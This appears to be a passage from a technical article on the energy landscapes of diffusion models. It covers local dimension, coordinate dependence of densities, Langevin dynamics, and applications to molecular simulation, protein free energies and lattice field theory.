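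The local dimension of the data depends on the noise level. Data that fill a long, thin strip in the plane have dimension 2 when the noise is far smaller than the strip's width, about 1 when it is between the width and the length, and 0 when it is much larger than the whole strip. Data on many closely spaced parallel lines go from dimension 1 to 2 as the noise grows past the spacing. For photographs, Guth and colleagues found that the dimension also varied between images, covering nearly the whole range from 0 to 4,096. Between noise levels of about 0.00003 and 0.1 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), images with high probability density had low local dimension even at small scales, while images with low density had almost full dimension even at large scales. Pixel rounding affects the results at the lowest of these noise levels.

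The variation in effective dimension between images is hard to reconcile with the manifold hypothesis if the surface has the same dimension everywhere. It also explains how differences in density become so large. Guth and colleagues prove that, averaged over noisy versions of an image y, −log p_σ rises by d − d_eff for each unit increase in log σ. If two images with d = 4,096 have effective dimensions of 1,000 and 3,000 over a tenfold range of σ, lowering the noise through that range multiplies the density around the first by 10³⁰⁹⁶ and around the second by 10¹⁰⁹⁶. The density therefore grows 10²⁰⁰⁰ times more around the simpler image, although neither image has become more common.

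### The mode depends on the coordinates

Suppose z is a standard normal number and x = e^z. The density of z peaks at 0, where x = 1. To find the density of x, we have to account for the stretching of the axis. A small interval around z becomes an interval e^z times as wide around x, so its probability is spread over that larger width:

p(x) = exp(−½(log x)²)/(x√(2π))

The derivative of log p(x) is −(log x + 1)/x, which is 0 at x = 1/e ≈ 0.37. The mode has moved from 1 to 0.37, but half of the samples are still below 1 and half above.

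| Point | −log density in z, relative to z = 0 | −log density in x, relative to x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| z = −1, x = 0.37 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| z = 0, x = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| z = 1, x = 2.72 | +0.5 | +1.5 |

The first row changes sign, so the order of the first two points reverses. The probability that a sample falls between them is 34% in both coordinate systems.

A change of coordinates lowers the log-density by the log of the factor by which it stretches a small volume. Uniform scaling preserves the order of log-densities, but most other changes do not. Digital photographs, for example, usually store a pixel as roughly the 1/2.2 power of its light intensity. If we converted the values back to light intensity, halving every stored value in a 4,096-pixel image would multiply its density by an extra factor of about 10¹⁴⁸⁰, and the finding that brightness hardly matters would no longer hold.

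A change of coordinates can even leave the energy landscape with a single valley. The deterministic sampler maps images to noise and back without losing information, so the starting noise gives a coordinate system for images. In those coordinates, an ideal model's density is a single Gaussian, however many modes it has in pixel space.

The effect of adding noise also depends on the coordinates, because noise that is equal across pixel values is unequal across their logarithms. Changing the representation before adding noise can make valleys merge in a different order or at different noise levels, even for the same data.

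### Learned latent spaces

In Stable Diffusion and EDM2, a separately trained network called the encoder compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, its latent representation. The diffusion model learns the density of these representations rather than of the pixels, so the positions and depths of the density's modes depend on the encoder as well as on the images.

Stable Diffusion represents a 512 by 512 pixel image with 16,384 latent numbers. Suppose a second encoder spread faces out by 1% more in each of those coordinates and left all other images where they were. The density of the faces would fall by a factor of about 10⁷¹, although faces would make up the same share of the training data. The distances between faces would also grow by 1%, so two neighbouring faces would keep separate valleys up to a noise level 1% higher. The critical scales that López Amado and colleagues measured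 on Stable Diffusion are distances in its latent space, so they can't be compared directly with scales from a model that uses another encoder.

Karczewski and colleagues found that the densest samples of Stable Diffusion 2.1 were also cartoon-like or blurry, and they measured their 84% correlation in a latent model. The link between density and detail therefore held for these encoders, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it for others. An encoder could pack detailed images tightly and spread plain ones widely, which would weaken or reverse the link.

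### Which comparisons hold

If −log p_σ differs by log 10 between two points, in the same coordinate system and at the same noise level, a noisy sample is ten times as likely to fall in a tiny ball around the point with the lower value as in an equally small ball around the other. The order of the two points may change at a different noise level, as the example with effective dimensions of 1,000 and 3,000 shows. To find out which of two valleys produces more samples, one has to add up the density over each whole valley or, more simply, count samples.

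Some comparisons don't depend on the coordinates. If two densities describe the same point, such as an image's density with and without a caption, a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. For noisy densities, this requires the same noise in both cases. Re-expressing the noisy point in new coordinates preserves the ratio, but adding the noise in a different coordinate system can change it.

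The sampler uses only the slope at its current position, so it doesn't need to find the lowest point of the landscape. It reaches typical samples because the noise, or the halved score in the deterministic version, accounts for volume. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the score points at the origin from everywhere, yet a deterministic sampler that starts at radius 4,434 with σ = 80 stops at radius 55.4. Changing coordinates doesn't alter the distribution of samples if the score and the noise change with them. For example, drawing z from its Gaussian and computing x = e^z gives the same distribution as sampling x from its own density, although the density of z peaks where x = 1 and the density of x peaks at x = 0.37.

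## What carries over from physics and what does not

A magnet or a protein in water has an energy function that stays the same when the temperature changes. It also constantly exchanges energy with a heat bath, the surrounding air or water. Left alone, it reaches equilibrium, in which every change happens as often as its reverse, a property physicists call detailed balance. These changes take place in real time, measured in seconds.

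A diffusion model lacks the first of these properties because E_σ changes with σ. The others hold only partly, and more fully when σ is fixed than during generation.

### Langevin dynamics at a fixed noise level

Langevin dynamics at a fixed σ repeats the update

x ← x + ½Δ · score(x) + √Δ ε

which is the earlier rule with η = ½Δ and −log p_σ as the energy. The random kicks play the part of the heat bath. Run this on a large cloud of points with density ρ. For small steps, the net flow of points at each place is

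½(ρ · score − ∇ρ)

Langevin dynamics at a fixed noise level σ has probability flow ρ ∇log p_σ − ∇ρ, where ρ is the current density of samples. The first term pulls samples toward higher density, and the second spreads them out through random kicks. When ρ = p_σ, both terms equal ∇p_σ, so they cancel and the flow is zero everywhere. This makes p_σ an equilibrium with detailed balance, so equilibrium language is exact here. Aarts, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Combining complex Langevin dynamics with score-based and energy-based diffusion models*, note that such a process typically converges to its Boltzmann distribution exponentially fast.

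Convergence can still take too long to be useful. For data at −1 and +1, with time measured as the sum of Δ, a point at σ² = 0.1 settles within its valley in about 0.2 units. Kramers' formula, a standard estimate of the time to escape over a barrier, gives about 31 units for a crossing to the other valley. At σ² = 0.05, settling takes 0.1 units and crossing about 1,600.

A learned score may also contain a circulation along the contours of the density. Then p_σ does not change over time, but the points keep moving around the contours in one direction, so there is no detailed balance.

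The sampler's heat bath is artificial. In a fluid, the same molecular collisions cause both the friction and the random kicks, so the temperature fixes the ratio between them. In a sampler, both are settings, and the deterministic sampler has no kicks. *Local Learning Rules for Out-of-Equilibrium Physical Generative Models* (2025) proposes hardware that is an exception, a network of coupled oscillators whose forces supply the score. The network's energy is physical and it runs in real time, but an experimenter would have to change its parameters during the run.

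### Two readings of generation

During generation, each step lowers σ² by Δ and moves the point by

x ← x + Δ · score(x) + √Δ ε

A step of the stochastic sampler adds the same amount of noise as a Langevin step, but its drift along the gradient of log p_σ is twice as large. Repeating this step without lowering σ would lead to a density proportional to p_σ², which is p_σ at half the temperature. Half of the drift, together with the noise, makes up a Langevin step, which leaves p_σ unchanged. The other half is a step of the deterministic sampler, which carries p_σ to the density at the next noise level.

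With an exact score, the points therefore have the correct density at every σ, whether or not they have had time to relax. Suppose the data are a Gaussian of variance 1 and σ falls from 10 to 0. If each step used only the Langevin half, the points would lag behind the changing density and end with a variance of 5.6, whereas the full step gives the correct variance of 1.

#### The adiabatic reading

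Ambrogioni describes generation as an adiabatic process, in which a slow variable moves while fast ones stay in equilibrium with it. The noisy point x is the slow variable, and the possible clean points y are the fast ones. The sampler moves x down the free energy E_σ of the clean points while adding random noise.

In physical systems, treating the fast variables as already in equilibrium given the slow ones is an approximation, because they need time to adjust. In a diffusion model it is exact, since Bayes' rule defines the distribution of the clean point y given x and the ideal denoiser returns its average directly. This is the best argument for the adiabatic reading, and it explains why a free energy appears in the equations. However, this equilibrium applies only to the clean points given x. The noisy point x is not in equilibrium with a bath, as the doubled pull shows.

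#### The non-equilibrium reading

*Generative diffusion models for lattice field theory* (Aarts, Habibi and colleagues, 2026) compares generation with stochastic quantisation, in which physicists sample a field by running Langevin dynamics on a known energy. In stochastic quantisation, the force law and the noise strength are constant, and one long run settles into equilibrium and then keeps producing samples. In a diffusion model, the force law comes from data, both it and the noise strength change during generation, and many short runs replace the long one.

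The distribution sampled by an equilibrium simulation eventually stops depending on its starting point. But if a diffusion sampler sends too many points toward one mode at high noise, it cannot correct the proportions once the barriers between modes have grown.

Stančević and Ambrogioni accept the link to non-equilibrium physics but warn against borrowing its usual measure of entropy, which quantifies how irreversible the forward noising is. They argue that the remaining uncertainty about the clean data is what matters for generating one sample.

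The two readings are compatible, because one describes the clean points at a given x and the other describes how x moves.

### Data from a real Boltzmann distribution

The comparison with physics should be literal when the training data come from a physical system in equilibrium. Molecular dynamics simulates the motion of atoms under known forces, with friction and thermal kicks. After a long run, the configurations follow exp(−U/kT)/Z, where U is the potential energy, T the physical temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. Plainer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Sampling and Simulation*, take the gradient of the logarithm. Z drops out, and at zero noise

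score(x) = −∇U(x)/kT

−log p is the physical energy divided by kT, plus a constant, and the score is the physical force divided by kT. The network can learn this scaled force from snapshots alone.

The noise level and the physical temperature remain separate, as in the Ising example. Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues (2025), in *Spacetime Geometry of Denoising in Diffusion Models*, write the energy of a clean configuration y, given a noisy one x, as

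U(y)/kT + ‖x − y‖²/2σ²

They run Langevin dynamics on a sequence of these energies, changing x and σ gradually, to guide a simulated molecule from one stable shape to another.

#### What the score means at larger noise

When σ is above zero, the score is an average force. Differentiating the blurred density is the same as blurring the derivative of the clean one, which gives

score(x) = ⟨−∇U(y)⟩/kT

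where the average is over the clean configurations that could have produced x. Averaging weakens stiff forces first. For a spring-like motion whose thermal spread is s, the score is the true force over kT multiplied by s²/(s² + σ²):

| Noise level σ (Å) | Share of the force left, stiff bond (s = 0.03 Å) | Share left, soft motion (s = 0.5 Å) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 99.6% |
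| 0.1 | 8% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 74% |

Modeling bonds accurately requires very low noise, where training is least stable. The score target, −ε/σ, grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so engineers usually train only down to some small positive σ.

#### The same model, sampled and simulated

Plainer and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a mixture of two Gaussians in the plane. The ordinary sampler reproduced both modes, but the energy the model learned at zero noise had a third mode and the wrong proportions, and a Langevin simulation on it gave wrong results. They traced the failure to low noise levels, where the learned densities don't change with σ as blurring requires, and added a penalty for this inconsistency to the training loss.

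In *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026) address the problem that low-noise scores hardly depend on the weights of separated modes. In a molecule, these weights are the populations of its different shapes, which chemists often want to know. They train the energies to classify which of several noise levels a sample came from. This classification depends on the ratio of the densities at those levels, which changes with the mode weights.

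#### Simulating proteins

Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Energy Consistency Enables Reliable Coarse-Grained Molecular Dynamics from Diffusion Models*, explain why a model can sample well but simulate badly. A bound on the ordinary sampler's error involves only the slope of the energy in space. For a simulation on the zero-noise energy, they prove a bound with a second term, the error in how the energy changes with noise, which ordinary training does not control directly. They add a loss for this term, on the same principle as the time loss in dual score matching.

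Nie and colleagues use coarse-grained models, which keep only some of the atoms, such as one per amino acid in a protein. The energy at zero noise is therefore already a free energy, averaged over the missing atoms. This free energy depends on the physical temperature, so a model trained on data from one temperature does not give the right energy for another. Nie and colleagues leave temperature-dependent energies to future work.

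The tests compared Langevin simulations that used the learned forces with long all-atom simulations. For four small proteins of 10 to 35 amino acids, the free energies of the main states were on average within 1 kcal/mol of the all-atom values. That is the usual standard of chemical accuracy, but at room temperature an error of that size changes the ratio of two populations by a factor of about five. For Villin, the largest protein, the ordinary energy-based model and Plainer and colleagues' method both missed large parts of the landscape. The model trained with the new loss recovered the main states, with errors more than ten times smaller than those of Plainer and colleagues' method.

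They also trained on 550 chains of eight amino acids and tested on 20 others. The free-energy errors were less than a fifth of those from Plainer and colleagues' method. Covering 80% of the low-energy shapes took a median of about 1,700 times less computation than the all-atom reference simulations. They have not yet shown that the models work on large proteins.

#### Time

The time in a simulation on a learned energy doesn't necessarily match real time, because the forces come from the data but the friction and the masses do not. Changing the friction changes how fast the molecule moves but leaves the Boltzmann distribution the same, so equilibrium snapshots can't determine speeds.

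Nie and colleagues compared transitions between states. For a protein called BBA, the probability of moving from one main state to another between adjacent frames was 0.135 with their method, against 0.126 in the all-atom simulation and 0.183 with the older method. This is good evidence that the states and the routes between them are right, but weaker evidence about rates, which also depend on friction and on how the frames of the two simulations match up.

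#### Reading back a known energy

A stricter test is to compare the learned score with forces that are known exactly. Xi and Chen (2026), in *Autonomous Emergence of Hamiltonian in Deep Generative Models*, did this for a chain of 20 to 50 magnetic spins. Each spin interacts with its nearest and next-nearest neighbours, and six numbers set the coupling strengths. The researchers trained a network on equilibrium snapshots without specifying which spins interact, then read its internal coefficients at almost zero noise for 2,000 unseen chains.

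The coefficients had a correlation of 0.993 with the true couplings. The coefficients for non-interacting pairs added up to 18% of the total for interacting pairs. By the formula for the score, each coefficient should equal the coupling divided by the temperature of 0.05, or 20 times the coupling. The ratio averaged 10.6 and varied by 18% among the six couplings. Correlation ignores overall scale, so these results show that the network found the relative strengths of the couplings but not the energy in units of temperature.

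They also trained networks on phenol, a 13-atom molecule, in simulated water. One network combined fixed force terms using constant coefficients, and another let the coefficients vary with the molecule's shape. The table gives the cosine similarity between the learned and true forces on new simulations, where 1 means the forces point in the same direction.

| Part of the force | Constant coefficients | Varying coefficients |
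|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.992 | 0.967 |
| Bond lengths | 0.965 | 0.943 |
| Bond angles | 0.978 | 0.954 |
| Rotations about bonds | 0.993 | 0.929 |
| Out-of-plane bending | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Pairs of atoms three bonds apart | 0.177 | 0.066 |
| More distant pairs | 0.410 | −0.020 |

The model's total forces are nearly perfect, but it fails almost completely on the forces between non-bonded atoms. This failure barely shows in the total because stiff bonds and angles dominate it, yet the weaker forces strongly influence how larger molecules fold and bind.

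*Unsupervised Thermodynamics of Molecular Diffusion Models* (Xi, 2026) found the same pattern in alanine dipeptide, a small test molecule. The correlation between learned and true energies was 0.92 for bond angles and −0.18 for direct forces between non-bonded atoms.

#### Free energies that survive the noise

Adding noise to a density spreads out its probability but keeps the total the same. Xi uses this to show that the total partition function doesn't change either, so the free-energy difference between two molecular systems is the same at every noise level σ. Noise also makes the two systems' distributions overlap, which makes the difference easier to estimate.

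Xi tested this by replacing a hydrogen atom with fluorine in a small molecule inside a protein pocket. Direct estimates from the two ends disagreed by 28 to 33 kT. The noise-based method gave −24.74 kT, against −25.82 kT from a standard calculation with 19 intermediate states. Repeated runs varied by about 0.10 kT, so most of the 1.08 kT error is bias.

That version used energies from the physical force field. A version using only coordinates and labels for the two systems recovered a relative free energy to within about 0.8 kT for the same replacement. For a replacement at another atom, the error was 1.4 kT relative to an independent reference.

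### Fields on a lattice

In lattice field theory, physicists represent a quantum field by its values on a grid and sample configurations with probability proportional to exp(−S). The action S takes the place of U/kT and usually has a known formula. Standard simulations become very slow near a critical point, which is one reason to try diffusion models.

#### A distribution without a formula

For some theories S is complex, so exp(−S) is not a probability. Complex Langevin dynamics avoids this by letting the variables take complex values. Its samples follow an ordinary probability distribution, but nobody has a formula for it. In 2025, Aarts and colleagues trained diffusion models on such samples from a model with one variable, which has a real and an imaginary part in the complex dynamics. Their score network had a small rotational part, so they switched to an energy network.

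The 2026 paper by Aarts and colleagues uses the learned energy in an ordinary Metropolis simulation, which accepts or rejects random moves according to the energy change. The learned distribution has the same two peaks and width as a histogram of the training samples. The true distribution is exactly zero outside a strip of half-width 0.303, but a network with finite energies can only make the probability there very small.

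According to the paper, the diffusion model learns whatever the complex Langevin simulation samples, so it can't repair a simulation that converges to the wrong answer. The paper does not yet apply the method to a field with many variables.

#### Correcting a learned path

Kanwar and Vega (2026), in *Annealed sampling of diffusion models in lattice field theory*, start from a known action, so they can correct the model's mistakes. They train an energy for every noise level, fix the last one to the true action, and move samples through the levels in n stages. At each stage, they multiply a sample's weight by the exponential of minus the energy change, then run a few Monte Carlo steps to bring the sample closer to equilibrium at the new level. The weighted averages are correct even if the learned energies are inaccurate.

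Poor energies show up as widely varying weights, which waste samples. If the Monte Carlo steps work well, the variance of the log-weight is about

(1/n) ∫₀¹ Var[∂E_t/∂t] dt

where t runs from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the target. As n grows, the samples stay in equilibrium throughout, the quasi-static limit that Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues described. The cost can be high. Suppose 1,024 independent Gaussian variables, as many as a 32 by 32 grid has sites, must shrink in variance by a factor of 100. At a constant rate of shrinking, the integral is about 10,900, so a variance of 1 takes about 10,900 stages. Doubling the number of sites doubles the number of stages.

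Kanwar and Vega reduce the computation required by also moving the samples along the learned score. In tests on a scalar field and on a magnet-like model with three-component spins, the method followed the predicted scaling and was significantly more efficient than sampling without a learned part. Taking more steps does not make an ordinary diffusion sampler exact, because the quality of the network limits its accuracy.

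### Images and text

Photographs and text have no U to compare with −log p. The frequency of an image depends on what people chose to photograph and which images a collector kept. An error like the third mode in Plainer and colleagues' example could go unnoticed in an image model, since its samples would look right. A good overall match could also hide the loss of a weak component, as it did for phenol. Nobody could check for such a loss component by component, because nobody could list the components.

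Some checks don't require a separately known energy function. Adding noise to held-out photographs gives true samples of p_σ. One check runs Langevin dynamics at fixed σ from these samples and tests whether their distribution stays the same, as it would with an exact score. This tests the slopes inside each valley, but it is a weak test of the relative depths of separated valleys. A short run seldom crosses between valleys, and when it doesn't, a model with the wrong depths would still pass.

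The energies of activations in a language model raise the same difficulty. These activations come from a computation rather than a system in contact with a heat bath, so there is no force on them to measure.
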